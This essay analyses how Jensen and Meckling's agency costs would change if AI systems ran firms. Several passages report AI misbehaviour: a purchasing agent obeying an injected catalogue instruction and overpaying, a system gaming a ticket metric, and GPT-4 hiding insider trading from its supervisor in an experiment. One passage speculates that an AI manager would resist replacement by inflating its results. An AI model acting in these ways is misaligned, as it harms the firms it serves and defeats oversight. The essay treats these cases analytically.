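# Jensen and Meckling's agency costs when corporate managers are AI systems

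## Jensen and Meckling's three kinds of agency cost

Agency costs are the money spent and the value lost when people have someone else make decisions on their behalf. In a large company, shareholders own the business and hired executives run it, and the executives do not always do what the owners would have done. Owners spend money on monitoring the executives, executives spend money on showing that they can be trusted, and some value is still lost. Economists have studied these costs since the 1970s with human managers in mind. AI systems can now do a good part of an executive's work, so we can ask which of these costs would remain if the manager were an AI system, and which new ones it would create.

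Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that the directors of joint-stock companies, who manage other people's money, could not be expected to guard it as carefully as partners guard their own. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means made the "separation of ownership and control" a standard topic in 1932. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976), two economists at the University of Rochester, divided the loss from this separation into parts that one can, at least in principle, add up. Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, calls their paper the most cited in financial economics.

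Gindis (2020), in *On the origins, meaning and influence of Jensen and Meckling's definition*, recounts that colleagues accused Jensen and Meckling of plagiarising the economist Armen Alchian, and that the first journal rejected their paper outright. One colleague asked what was new, since accountants had talked about stewardship for decades. According to Gindis, one new element was that Jensen and Meckling counted the costs the agent bears as well as those the principal bears.

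### The definitions

An agency relationship, in the 1976 paper, is a contract under which one or more persons (the principals) engage another person (the agent) to perform a service for them, and hand over some authority to decide. In a company the principals are the shareholders and the agent is the manager. If both sides look after their own interests, the agent will sometimes decide differently from how the principals would wish. Agency costs are the sum of three things that follow from this:

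- monitoring expenditures, which the principal makes to observe and control the agent;
- bonding expenditures, which the agent makes to guarantee that he will not harm the principal, or will compensate the principal if he does;
- the residual loss, which is the value the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from the best ones.

Two footnotes in the paper change how one should read this list, and it is easy to miss both.

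Jensen and Meckling use "monitoring" to mean more than observing the agent. They include every effort to control the agent "through budget restrictions, compensation policies, operating rules, etc." Monitoring expenditures therefore include an auditor's bill and the cost of running a bonus plan or a rule that the board must approve any purchase above $10 million. By this definition, the permissions a firm sets for an AI system, such as which accounts it can draw on and which contracts it can sign, also count as monitoring, even if nobody reviews the system's logs.

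The other footnote defines the residual loss more narrowly, as the loss that remains given the optimal amount of monitoring and bonding. It does not measure the damage an unsupervised manager would do. Past some point, another dollar of supervision saves less than a dollar, so a sensible principal stops there and accepts the remaining loss. A well-governed firm can therefore still have a sizeable residual loss.

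### Who bears the cost when an owner sells shares

Jensen and Meckling build their main model around an owner-manager who sells part of his firm. While he owns all of it, a dollar the firm spends on his comfort costs him a full dollar. Once he owns 95 percent, it costs him 95 cents, and he spends somewhat more. At 50 percent, it costs him 50 cents. Their examples of these perks, which they call non-pecuniary benefits, include office furnishings, charitable gifts, buying supplies from friends and "a larger than optimal computer to play with".

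Jensen and Meckling use perks as a convenient stand-in and warn against taking them for the whole problem. They thought the most important conflict was probably that a manager with a small stake has less reason to do the tiring work of finding new ventures or learning new technologies, which leaves the firm worth less than it could be. The same arithmetic applies to withheld effort as to perks.

Suppose a firm is worth $100 million if its manager takes no perks. Perks that cost the firm $*F* million reduce its value by that amount and are worth $4√*F* million to him. The square root means that he values the first perks highly and later ones less and less.

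As sole owner he has 100 − *F* + 4√*F*. One more dollar of perks gives him 2/√*F* dollars' worth of pleasure and costs him one dollar, so he stops where 2/√*F* = 1, at *F* = 4. The firm is then worth 96 and the perks are worth 8 to him, for a total of 104.

Now he sells half of the firm. A dollar of perks costs him only 50 cents, so he spends on them until 2/√*F* = ½, at *F* = 16. The firm is then worth 84. A naive buyer, who expects his spending on perks to stay the same, would pay 48 for half of a firm worth 96. The seller would then hold 48 in cash, shares worth 42 and perks worth 16, for a total of 106, and the buyer would have lost 6. But a buyer who expects the extra spending pays 42, which is what the half is worth, and loses nothing. The seller ends with 42 + 42 + 16 = 100, which is 4 less than he had before the sale.

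The paper's theorem on who bears agency costs says that a manager who sells part of his firm bears the whole fall in its value that follows from his change in behaviour. Suppose he keeps a share α, and the firm is worth *V′* once his behaviour has changed. The buyer pays (1 − α)*V′* for the rest, which is what those shares are worth, and the manager's remaining shares are worth α*V′*. His wealth after the sale is therefore *V′*, so it has fallen by as much as the firm's value.

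So the seller has a reason to accept monitoring. Suppose monitoring costs 1 and limits the firm's spending on his perks to 9. The firm is then worth 100 − 9 − 1 = 90, so each half is worth 45, and the perks are worth 12 to him. The sale price, his remaining half and the perks give him 45 + 45 + 12 = 102, compared with 100 without monitoring, so he will sign a contract that gives the buyer the right to monitor him.

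| $ millions | Perks, *F* | Monitoring | Value of firm | Cash from sale | Shares he keeps | Worth of perks to him | His total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole owner | 4 | 0 | 96 | 0 | 96 | 8 | 104 |
| Half sold, no monitoring | 16 | 0 | 84 | 42 | 42 | 16 | 100 |
| Half sold, with monitoring | 9 | 1 | 90 | 45 | 45 | 12 | 102 |

Agency costs in the last row are 104 − 102 = 2. Monitoring accounts for 1 and residual loss for the other 1. If monitoring were free and perks stayed at 9, he would have 91 + 12 = 103, which is still 1 short of 104.

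In the model, it makes no difference who pays. If the manager himself pays 1 for an outside audit that constrains him equally well, the firm is worth 91, and he again has 45.5 + 45.5 + 12 − 1 = 102. The 1 is now a bonding expenditure. Jensen and Meckling's examples of bonding are a promise to have the accounts audited, an explicit bond against malfeasance, and contractual limits on the manager's power to make decisions. They note that such contractual limits also make the firm miss some profitable opportunities.

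The example also shows why the residual loss has to be measured after *optimal* monitoring. Suppose the buyer could spend 3 on monitoring instead of 1 and hold perks down to 4, the level a sole owner would choose. The residual loss would be zero, but the firm would be worth 93, the manager would have 93 + 8 = 101, and both sides would do better to keep the cheaper monitoring and accept some residual loss. If the price of full control then fell from 3 to 1.5, the manager would have 102.5 and the firm should switch. Agency costs would drop from 2 to 1.5 even though monitoring expenditures rose from 1 to 1.5. Cheaper supervision can easily lead firms to spend more on it, so a growing monitoring budget is no evidence that agency costs have grown.

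### Whether the manager's enjoyment counts

The figure of 2 calculated above counts the manager's enjoyment of the perks as a benefit to him. Jensen and Meckling define agency costs both with and without that benefit. Gross agency costs are the fall in the firm's market value. With monitoring, that is 96 − 90 = 6, made up of 1 for monitoring and a drop of 5 from the extra perks. Net agency costs are the manager's loss of welfare after counting what the perks are worth to him, which is the 2. Without monitoring, the gross figure is 12 and the net figure is 4. The owner-manager tries to minimize the net figure, since he both pays for the perks and enjoys them. Jensen and Meckling use their terms a little loosely here, since they also call the gross fall in value "a measure of" the residual loss.

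When a hired manager never owned the firm, the shareholders' loss is closer to the gross figure. They can recover part of it only if pleasant working conditions let them pay a lower salary, which the model rules out by holding the salary fixed. The distinction between gross and net loss matters even more when the manager is an AI system, because the offset of 4√*F* exists only if someone benefits from the spending. If an AI manager wastes a million dollars and neither the system nor its supplier benefits, the gross and net losses are both a million dollars.

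### How far the pricing argument carries

Agency costs in this model are not a reason to keep a firm under one owner. The owner gives up 2 and gets 45 in cash, which he can spend, spread over other investments or put into a project he could not otherwise afford. He sells if having the cash is worth more to him than the 2 he gives up. Jensen and Meckling insist that the outcome is inefficient only compared with a world where getting managers to obey costs nothing, and no such world exists. By the same standard, an AI manager should be compared with the human manager the firm would otherwise have had.

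The proof assumes that buyers are right on average about how the manager will behave after the sale, and that their mistakes are independent from one firm to the next, so that an investor with many holdings can ignore them. These assumptions are tolerable for human managers, whose habits are familiar and whose failings differ, but they look weaker for AI. If a thousand firms ran on the same model and investors misjudged it, their errors would all be in the same direction, and holding shares in every firm would offer no protection.

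The argument also applies when no founder is selling shares. If investors expect an AI manager to cost a firm 5 more than the manager it replaces, the total value of the firm's shares should fall by about 5 when the board announces the appointment. The shareholders at that time bear the loss, because later buyers pay the lower price.

Jensen and Meckling deliberately leave several things out of their model. It covers a single period, so the manager has no career or reputation to protect. The outside shares carry no votes, and they leave the analysis of the right to hire and fire the manager to a later paper. That is a large omission for a manager who serves under a board. They treat the conflict with lenders separately, and they do not estimate how large any of these costs are in real companies.

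### The management fee is a separate item

*Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* (Rhee 2024), a law review article on AI systems as managers of firms, divides the total cost of a manager into the management fee and the managerial agency cost. A manager's salary is part of the fee, which pays for the work. Agency costs arise because the owners have to watch the manager, and the manager has to give them guarantees and still makes some decisions that are bad from their point of view. A firm that replaces a chief executive on $5 million a year with a $1 million software subscription saves $4 million in fees, but its agency costs could have risen or fallen.

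Jensen and Meckling keep the two apart by holding the manager's money wage constant. In practice, a manager's pay can include both, because their footnote counts compensation policy as monitoring. One workable way to divide it is to define the fee as what the firm would pay for the same work if it could dictate every decision at no cost. Anything the firm pays beyond that is a monitoring expenditure, such as the extra pay needed to get a cautious person to accept a salary that varies with the share price. Some perks also belong with the fee. The sole owner's first 4 of perks were worth 8 to him, which makes them a cheaper way to pay him than cash, and Jensen and Meckling treat perks at that level as part of the best pay package.

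Rhee thinks the fee would disappear with an AI manager, because the system has no use for wealth and would not ask for a share of the profits. He also argues that the purchase price is not a true economic cost, provided the system brings in at least what the firm paid for it, does not wear out as a machine does, and is not priced so high that the seller takes the whole saving. His argument depends largely on these conditions. A firm that rents its system by the month pays a fee just as one that pays a salary does, and a system that a better version overtakes within a year has depreciated, even if its code works as well as before. It seems safer to say that the firm still pays a fee, but to a vendor (the company that develops or supplies the system) instead of a manager. The size of that fee depends on competition among vendors and has little to do with the manager's indifference to money.

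### What the theory assumes about the agent

The agent in the 1976 paper has preferences of his own. Jensen and Meckling assume maximising behaviour by every individual, and Stulz says the central idea in Jensen's work is that individuals pursue their own objectives. In the example, the agency costs all come from the term 4√*F*. Without it, the manager would choose *F* = 0 whatever share he owned, even if no one monitored him.

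The manager also has wealth he can lose, in the form of a wage and a share of the firm. That is why a larger stake restrains him and why his promise to compensate the shareholders is credible. He can also make contracts. He agrees to be monitored because it raises the price of his shares, he buys bonds and audits on his own account, and courts hold him to what he signed. Jensen and Meckling define agency as a relationship between "persons", and they stress elsewhere that the state's power to enforce contracts shapes which contracts people write.

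Two of these assumptions fail for an AI system, because it has no property and cannot sign a contract in its own name. It is harder to say whether it has preferences in the relevant sense. But the definition of residual loss is broader than the model that illustrates it. It requires only that the agent's decisions differ from the best ones for the principal, whether because of greed, laziness or something else.

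### AI managers and the law on directors and officers

An AI manager, whatever its legal status, is an AI system that holds the decision authority of a senior executive. It sets prices, approves investments or hires staff without a human deciding each case, and it answers to a board of human directors. Rhee distinguishes AI as a tool, which helps people work, from AI as a "serf", which replaces their labour but remains the firm's property, and from AI as a manager, which he defines as a legal person separate from the firm. No such legal person exists yet. An AI manager as defined here is, in Rhee's terms, a serf with an executive's powers, and he calls it legally unremarkable for a firm to own an AI system that runs its daily business.

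The law is firmer about directors than about officers, the executives whom the board appoints. In Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, the *General Corporation Law* requires each director to be "a natural person", meaning a human being. Rhee holds that officers must also be human, and cites the Model Business Corporation Act, a template for state legislatures, under which boards appoint "individuals" to offices. Delaware's section on officers has no such wording, but it requires enough officers to sign the company's formal documents, so a cautious firm would keep a human in each formal office and delegate the decisions behind the signature to an AI system. This arrangement is possible because a Delaware company's business must be managed "by or under the direction of" its board, and direction need not mean daily management.

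Some kinds of business are exceptions. Shareholders of a close corporation, a company with few owners, can manage it themselves without a board, and those shareholders may be companies. Partnerships and limited liability companies can also have companies as managers. These exceptions don't directly allow an AI system to manage, because the statutes' lists of "persons" do not include one. Delaware also lets a company's charter depart from the rule that the board manages, though legal scholars disagree about how far. Rhee reads the clause as allowing a charter to restrict the board but not, in general, to abolish it. Daeenabi argues in the *Hastings Law Journal* that American companies should have the option of appointing AI directors alongside human ones. Rhee would allow AI managers with legal personhood only in private, noncorporate firms, because he thinks large corporations matter too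 much to society for the experiment.

Other countries vary in strictness. British law requires at least one human director but otherwise lets companies serve as directors of other companies, according to the Law Society of Scotland's *Corporate directors*. A stricter provision, *Companies Act 2006, Section 156A*, would allow only natural persons to be directors, but Gateley's *Directors disqualification and corporate directors* notes that it was not yet in force. Mishcon de Reya's *Companies House reform* describes a planned exception for corporate directors whose own boards are entirely human, with the timing unclear. In Germany, members of both the management board and the supervisory board must be individuals of full legal capacity, according to *The Legal Future*, from the law firm blog Lexin Legal. That would bar an AI system from formal membership of either board.

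A few organisations have given AI systems corporate roles before the law has provided for it. Rhee mentions a Polish company that named an AI robot as its chief executive. In October 2025 Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced an AI system called SKAI as an independent board member with voting rights (*First in the Region*, 2025). Birchall (2026), in *Bots in the boardroom*, reports that SKAI voted on every item at its first meeting and remains on the board as a pilot, although the country's financial regulator considers the appointment a breach of national law. A head-hunter Birchall interviewed knew of other boards that had given a bot a vote but called this "very uncommon".

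The usual reason for requiring humans is that somebody has to answer for what the company does. Bar and Bench's *Can Indian company law accommodate AI directors?* argues that in India, where some offences by company officers carry prison terms and depend on intent, naming an AI system as the responsible officer would leave no one responsible. With an AI manager under a human board, the directors remain responsible, and their burden may be heavier than before. Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees or outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. The statute describes those experts as persons. Rhee suspects that a board that followed an AI system without being able to explain how it reached its conclusions could look like a rubber stamp and might lose that protection.

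## The argument that an AI manager has no agency costs

The manager in Jensen and Meckling's example overspends only because he enjoys the perks. An AI system does not enjoy office furnishings or have friends to buy supplies from, which suggests a short argument:

1. Agency costs come from the manager's self-interest.
2. An AI system has no self-interest.
3. Therefore a firm with an AI manager has no agency costs.

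The premise that agency costs come from self-interest is close to how economists usually present the theory. Stulz traces the costs in Jensen's work to conflicts between people with different interests. *Agency Theory*, a review of the field, describes the agency problem as occurring when cooperating parties divide work and have different goals. But the conclusion that an AI manager has no agency costs requires self-interest to be their only cause. If it is just the main cause, an AI manager has lower agency costs but still has some. The argument also assumes that nobody else's interests could come between the shareholders and the manager's decisions.

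### The Romney Principle

In August 2011 Mitt Romney, then running for US president, told a heckler at the Iowa State Fair that corporations are people, because everything they earn ultimately goes to people. Rhee bases what he calls the Romney Principle on this remark. It holds that humans ultimately get the money, however many companies own other companies along the way. An AI system could manage a firm, or even hold a formal membership in one, but it could not be the final owner, because it would presumably have no use for wealth.

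Rhee then applies the idea to loyalty. He traces agency costs to "human foibles", and thinks that much of the complicated litigation over companies is about people fighting for larger shares of a fixed amount of value. A manager's legal duties are fairly simple: to take care, avoid conflicts of interest, not enrich themselves, and not break the law. Cases get hard because courts have to work out people's motives. He argues that a manager without avarice, ego or hidden motives would be a better fiduciary (someone whom the law requires to act in another's interest).

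His conclusion is more cautious than the three-line argument. He expects agency costs to be "lower", and only if someone has trained the system properly and given it the right priorities. In a footnote, he also assumes that an AI manager could make terrible business decisions. This matters little for his legal argument, since courts do not hold directors liable for bad decisions reached by a rational process or in good faith. It matters more for agency costs, because a terrible decision adds to the residual loss even if no one was disloyal.

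A bigger restriction is that Rhee's argument assumes an AI manager that nobody owns. If humans own and control the system, he expects them to reintroduce agency costs. A firm that appointed an AI manager under present law would own or rent it, so by Rhee's own reasoning the firm would not get the full benefit.

### Fidelity to a goal

Armour and Eidenmüller (2020), in *Self-Driving Corporations?*, reach a similar conclusion without considering an AI system's preferences. They write that automated decisions "do not lack fidelity". A human manager may bend an instruction to suit himself, but an algorithm pursues whatever goal people set for it, precisely and thoroughly, and acts in neither good nor bad faith. Each decision a firm automates therefore leaves people one less opportunity to serve their own interests, and the firm also needs fewer people.

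They had the machine learning of 2020 in mind, mostly programs that learned from labelled examples to predict one measurable thing, such as which sales leads were worth following. They did not expect these programs to replace top executives. Such a program is faithful almost by definition, because it only estimates the quantity its builders chose. An AI manager built on a language model has to interpret instructions in ordinary English, and its training has shaped how it will interpret them before the board writes any, so the firm has to find out whether it is faithful.

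Even a perfectly faithful system would be faithful only to the goal as somebody wrote it down.

### Losses without a conflict of interest

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) describes a case in which a firm loses money even though everyone inside it wants the right thing. An AI system buys supplies for a manufacturer by comparing quotes and placing orders. A seller's catalogue page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The system complies, which leaves it only one seller to choose from, and it places forty orders at 20 percent above the market price before the monthly review. If each order would have cost $50,000 at market prices, the firm has overpaid by $400,000.

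Darapaneni and colleagues accept that an AI system has no interests of its own, but they argue that agency costs remain. They list three reasons why the system's decisions can still differ from the ones its principal would have made.

The principal cannot write down the whole objective, and the system optimises the part that he did write. Their example is a customer service system with orders to resolve tickets quickly, which closes them unresolved. A board that tells an AI manager to raise this year's operating margin could easily get a firm that has stopped maintaining its factories. Armour and Eidenmüller describe a related danger, "dashboard myopia": the firm attends to what it can measure, such as turnover or the share price, and overlooks long-term risks. Human managers do this too, of course. But a human who neglects the factories usually knows that the board would object, and some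 humans will raise the matter without waiting for an instruction. (A better objective also costs money to write.)

The system also acts on information that the principal never sees and would have rejected, as it did with the catalogue page. A human buyer might have believed a false price, but would hardly have obeyed an instruction to forget that the competitor existed.

Their remaining reason is hidden action, a term from economist Bengt Holmström's 1979 work. The principal observes outcomes, here the forty orders, but not the steps and reasoning that led to them. It seems wrong to count this as a separate cause. In Holmström's theory, hidden action does damage because the manager dislikes effort and makes less of it when nobody can tell. If he shared the shareholders' preferences, their inability to watch him would do no harm. For an agent without interests of its own, hidden action only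 prolongs bad decisions that have other causes. If someone had read the purchasing system's reasoning after the first order, the loss would have been $10,000.

A defender of the original argument could reply that all of this is error, which a theory of agency costs was never meant to cover. The objection has some force, because if all errors counted, every business failure would be an agency cost. One workable test is whether the owner would have made the same decision in the manager's position. If a sound investment fails because of an unforeseeable drought, the owner would have lost the money too, so delegation did not cause the loss. But an owner doing his own purchasing would have ignored the instruction in the catalogue. The firm lost $400,000 because it had delegated the decision, so the loss fits Jensen and Meckling's definition.

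The case also shows a drawback of the Romney Principle. Shareholders usually deal with a self-interested manager by tying his pay to their interests. Darapaneni and colleagues write that incentive pay "has no purchase" with an AI system. Because the system is indifferent to money, money doesn't tempt it, but the firm also can't use pay to influence it and must rely on supervision and limits built into the system.

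The argument is theoretical and doesn't establish how large the losses are. Its proponents point out that nobody has measured the harm per unreviewed action in a real deployment. But one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that there are no agency costs without self-interest, and the purchasing case is a plausible one.

### Wanting money and having a use for it

Rhee argues that an AI system has no self-interest because it would have no use for wealth, but this reason supports less than it seems to.

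People want money partly to enjoy it and partly to get other things done. Rhee himself draws this distinction when he says that an AI system might hold a stake in a firm as an "instrumental" owner, though never as an ultimate one. The same distinction applies to management. Suppose a board tells an AI manager to maximise the firm's market share over ten years. The system has no wish to be rich, but it can use money that isn't paid out as dividends to advertise or buy a competitor. If it pursues its target well, it will keep cash that the shareholders would rather have, much as a human manager who likes running a large company does. Being replaced in year three would also get in the way of a ten-year target, so a system that planned far enough ahead would have a reason to avoid replacement, for instance by making its results look better than they were.

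In that example the troublesome goal came from the board, but training can produce others. Developers train these systems partly by rewarding outputs that score well, and a system may learn to pursue high scores or approval instead of what the scores were supposed to measure. It then behaves as if it had goals of its own. The shareholders' loss depends only on what the system decides, whether or not it has goals in the way a person does. Software doesn't spend a salary, but it takes experiments to find out how strong these tendencies are in current systems.

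The premise is even weaker in Rhee's setting. He imagines a system with self-awareness and agency, which he defines as the capacity to think and act upon volition. It is odd to assume that a manager with a will would want only what its makers installed. Perhaps it would, but then the argument depends on what they installed, and the absence of greed adds very little to it.

Even an unselfish manager can impose agency costs. Jensen and Meckling include charitable gifts in their list of perks. A manager who gives the firm's money to a hospital keeps none of it, but the shareholders lose as much as if he had spent it on carpets. They need a manager who pursues their goals, and a manager with no desires of its own will not necessarily do that.

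### The people who choose the system

In their 2020 law review article *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy*, Enriques and Zetzsche attack the assumption that only the manager's interests matter. The fallacy in their title is comparing supposedly perfect machines with failure-prone humans. They adapt the idea from the economist Harold Demsetz, who in 1969 criticised the habit of measuring real institutions against an unattainable ideal.

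Enriques and Zetzsche argue in *Corporate Technologies and the Fallacy of Tech Nirvana*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that corporate agency problems "cannot be coded away". They are writing about software that helps to govern companies, for example by setting executives' pay, screening candidates for top jobs or checking compliance with the law. They do not discuss an AI manager in the sense used here, but their main point also applies to one. Somebody selects the system, decides what it should aim at and controls which data it gets. If that person's interests differ from the shareholders', the system will reflect that person's interests. In their example, a firm's managers control the algorithm that designs their pay packages. Even if it processes all the relevant information perfectly, it will produce the package that suits the managers best.

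When an AI system replaces the human chief executive, the opportunity to bias the firm's software for private gain passes to the directors and to whoever maintains the system for them. For example, a director might own 1 percent of the firm and 40 percent of a freight company. The AI manager awards freight contracts by scoring the bids, and the director sits on the committee that sets the weights. He argues for giving a lot of weight to years of service to the firm, a criterion on which his freight company leads. The system then awards his company a contract for $2 million more than an equally good rival had asked. He loses $20,000 as a shareholder of the firm, but if the extra $2 million is all profit for the freight company, his share of it is $800,000.

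The director is making the same calculation that the owner-manager made about perks, and the AI manager has followed its settings exactly. If he had voted to give his own company the contract, the conflict of interest would have been obvious, but a vote on scoring weights looks like a technical matter. A human chief executive might also have asked why long service suddenly counted for so much. Enriques and Zetzsche worry about this loss of suspicion. Experienced directors know that a chief executive selects what they see, and they have learned to second-guess him. They may find it harder to doubt information from a machine that appears to have no stake in the matter.

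Software could, however, make this kind of self-dealing easier to detect than it is now, provided that someone without a conflict of interest looks for it. A firm that keeps old versions of the file containing a scoring weight can find out who asked for a change to the weight, whereas a conversation over lunch between a director and a chief executive leaves no trace.

Enriques and Zetzsche doubt that competition among vendors would solve the problem by rewarding those with a reputation for systems that serve shareholders. They expect a few large suppliers to dominate, and they note that suppliers have to please whoever makes the purchase. If those buyers' interests already matched the shareholders' perfectly, there would be no agency problem for the software to solve. A good reputation is also less useful the more a firm customizes the product. This last point seems the most important for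 an AI manager. A vendor might credibly vouch for an underlying model that many firms could use (leaving aside the vendor's own interests), but it cannot vouch for the objectives and scoring weights that one firm's directors have chosen.

Enriques and Zetzsche accept that machines should be judged against human performance, and by that standard language models have considerably weakened one of their arguments. They argued in 2020 that boards would survive partly because machines could not handle delicate dealings with people or decisions that past data could not answer. Their argument about conflicts of interest is as strong as it was, because it does not depend on what machines can do.

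They concede that the core problems of corporate governance may be solved "only when humans relinquish corporate control to machines", and add that by then people will have more pressing things to worry about. An AI manager under a human board doesn't meet that condition, because humans keep control by design. Complete machine control of a firm would end the self-dealing of the humans in charge, but the shareholders would still be human, and the machines could still be pursuing a badly stated goal, with nobody left in a position to correct it.

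### Fewer human decisions with larger effects

Even Armour and Eidenmüller, who say that automated decisions do not lack fidelity, expect the conflict to move elsewhere. They predict that the remaining agency costs will become "strategic". As a firm automates its routine decisions, people are left to decide which system to use, how to test it and what goals to give it, and each of these decisions affects a large part of the business. Managers or directors might use them to entrench themselves, for instance. Total agency costs may therefore "just change shape" rather than fall. For example, a firm would lose the same $10 million if 200 managers each wasted $50,000 a year or if five people with control over an AI system each caused $2 million of losses.

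A single setting can affect many decisions, as the rate of return that the AI manager requires before it approves an investment does. Suppose the shareholders' money could earn 8 percent elsewhere at similar risk. A project that costs $10 million today and pays $18 million in five years is then worth 18/1.08⁵ = $12.25 million, so approving it gains the firm $2.25 million. Now suppose a director whose share options pay out in two years persuades the board to require 15 percent, in the name of discipline. At that rate the same project is worth 18/1.15⁵ = $8.95 million, and the AI manager rejects it. If much of the spending on such projects would have been deducted from profits immediately, rejecting them raises profits over the next two years, and perhaps the value of his options. Some human division heads would have argued for exceptions or found a way around the rule, but the AI manager applies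 it to every project. Rejecting a hundred projects like this one would lose the firm $225 million in value.

Armour and Eidenmüller also expect that in firms run entirely by machines, goal setting will replace agency problems. German law, for example, requires managers to act in the company's best interests, and someone would have to turn that into a precise goal, with a time horizon and a rule for conflicts between aims. They are right that the difficulty will lie in setting the goal, but it seems misleading to treat this as separate from the agency problem. If the people who set the goal choose a horizon that suits themselves, they are agents in the ordinary sense. If they choose badly in good faith, the AI manager's decisions still differ from those that would be best for the shareholders, and the difference is a residual loss.

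### The version that survives

The three-line argument fails, but a narrower one holds. An AI manager takes no perks for its own enjoyment and does not avoid tiring work because it would rather rest. The part of agency costs that comes from a human manager's private comfort should therefore disappear when an AI replaces that manager. That part may well be large, since it includes withheld effort as well as perks. The saving is real only if training has not left the system with tendencies that do similar damage and the people who configure it do not take the perks themselves.

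In the example of the owner who sold half his firm, gross agency costs with monitoring came to 6. An AI manager would save the 5 spent on extra perks, but it would add losses from incomplete objectives, bad information, and the private interests of whoever chooses its settings. The firm would also still have to pay for supervision, because no one can distinguish a perfectly loyal system from a disloyal one without checking. On agency costs alone, the AI manager is the better choice if these losses and the cost of supervision total less than 6, which we cannot infer from its lack of greed.

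## Monitoring expenditures

Jensen and Meckling count observation, pay policy, rules and budget limits as monitoring. With an AI manager, incentive pay loses its purpose and rules become cheaper to enforce. Recording what the manager does costs almost nothing, but judging the record may cost more than it did with a human manager. Testing the AI before it takes up the job is an evaluation cost, since monitoring covers only a manager already at work.

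### Incentive pay

Executives want extra pay for the risk they bear when part of their income depends on the share price. Suppose a candidate would accept either $5 million in cash or a package of cash and options worth $6.5 million on average. The extra $1.5 million is a monitoring expenditure, and the company doesn't have to pay it when an AI system does the job.

The firm also loses the ability to influence its manager through pay, unless a developer trains the system to care about its own bank balance. In *Governing AI Agents*, a law review article on agency law and economics, Kolt (2025) quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that such training would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to solve.

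Kolt adds that pay would often address the wrong problem, because human agents tend to fail through lack of motivation and AI agents through lack of competence. For example, a customer service system might misstate company policy in an unfamiliar situation. The contrast is slightly oversimplified, since human managers also make honest mistakes, and a system that has learned to pursue high scores has something closer to a motivation problem. Still, a bonus would not fix the misstated policy or the pursuit of high scores.

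The people who configure and supervise the system respond to money, so the firm has to think about their pay rather than the system's. A reviewer whose bonus depends on this year's profit has a reason to approve whatever raises that profit.

### Rules and budget limits

A rule that a human executive must bring purchases above $10 million to the board works because he expects trouble if he breaks it, so someone must be able to notice when he does. With an AI manager, the payment system can reject the transaction. Darapaneni and colleagues divide a system's authority into the data it may read, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. A firm could let its AI manager read the payroll but not infer who is likely to fall ill, or let it draft a contract but not sign one. Wider rights to act reduce spending on review but increase the number of things that can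 go wrong.

Enforcing limits on an AI manager is cheap compared with devising the right ones. A manager with a $10 million limit per contract might sign two $6 million contracts with the same supplier, not to evade the limit but because that was the quickest way to get the goods. A limit on total commitments to one supplier would prevent this. Tight limits also lose the firm business. If a $12 million bargain is available for an hour and the board takes two days to meet, the firm misses it, however good the manager's judgment.

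An AI manager may hand tasks to other AI systems, which hand parts of them on again. Darapaneni and colleagues calculate that if each handover preserves 97 percent of the original intent, a chain of five loses about 14 percent and a chain of ten about 26 percent. The 97 percent is only an illustration. Their remedy is that no system may pass on more authority than it received. Software can enforce this at every step, which is more than most human hierarchies manage, but it only limits the damage from a misunderstood instruction. The instruction remains misunderstood. (When a vendor offers such limits as a guarantee, their cost belongs under bonding.)

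### Recording and judging

A firm can log every document an AI manager opens, every payment it orders and every instruction it gives to another system. A human executive leaves emails and minutes, but no record of most phone calls or of his thinking. Darapaneni and colleagues want the AI manager's record to run from the source data through the decision to its effects, with an entry for each handover. They also point out that a firm that cannot reconstruct what its systems did cannot know what its supervision is worth. Storing these records costs very little compared with an executive's salary.

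An AI manager's explanations of its actions deserve less trust than the rest of its log. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe a 2023 experiment in which Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4, a much older language model, trade stocks for a simulated firm. GPT-4 traded on inside information and hid the real reason from its supervisor, although nobody had told it to deceive. If separate software records payments and contracts, that record is safer evidence than the manager's explanations and just as cheap.

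Somebody then has to judge whether the decisions were good. Kolt expects this to be expensive for systems that work at superhuman speed and scale, especially when they do unintuitive things or make business decisions that are inherently hard to evaluate. He also cites Rebecca Crootof and her co-authors' point that it is circular for firms to rely on humans to check systems whose purpose is to do better than humans. The volume of decisions adds to the expense. If an AI manager makes 2,000 decisions a day and each needs five minutes of a person's attention, the firm needs about 21 full-time reviewers.

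Part of what a firm spends on reviewing an AI manager's decisions is a cost it already had. Before the firm appointed the AI manager, its division heads and their staff made many of the same decisions and checked one another's work, and the firm paid for the checking through their salaries. The firm spends more on review than before if the AI manager makes more decisions than they did, for example by changing prices every hour instead of every quarter, or if each review costs more.

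Catalini and colleagues give a reason to expect the second. They model the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying the result. The automation cost equals the task's complexity divided by the product of computing power and accumulated knowledge, so it falls as either grows. The verification cost is *w* × *t* / *S*, where *w* is the expert's wage, *t* is the time until anyone can tell whether the result was right, and *S* is the expert's experience. That time may be milliseconds for a programming error and years for a venture capital investment. Experience shortens the wait because an expert can often foresee the outcome, but more experienced experts charge more. If one reviewer has twice the experience of another and three times the wage, verification by the first costs 50 percent more.

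Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that machines can do cheaply minus the share that people can affordably check. If the shares are 80 and 50 percent, the gap is 30 points. The share of all tasks that machines would do without affordable checking is then between 30 and 50 percent, because people may be able to check some tasks that machines cannot do. They expect the gap to widen because computing power grows faster than human attention. They also expect a shortage of reviewers, because people learn to judge work by doing it and firms are automating the junior jobs in which they learned. Simulated practice might replace some of that training.

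This argument is theoretical, and part of it applies less to AI managers than it first appears to. The formula counts the whole wait for a result as a cost, on the grounds that the reviewer remains liable until the result is known. In practice, a board might pay an expert for three days' work reviewing a five-year investment, whether a human or an AI proposed it. The board would also have to wait five years to learn whether a human chief executive had been right. Slow feedback therefore makes all executives hard to judge. It makes an AI manager more expensive to monitor than a human only if there are more slow decisions to check or the reviewers are harder to find. Verification also becomes cheap once somebody can write the check as explicit rules. Catalini and colleagues count such a check, for example a software test, as ordinary automatable work. Matching invoices to deliveries should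 therefore get cheaper, while judging whether to enter the Brazilian market may not.

### How much to review

No firm has to review everything. Darapaneni and colleagues write the expected cost per decision as

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa).

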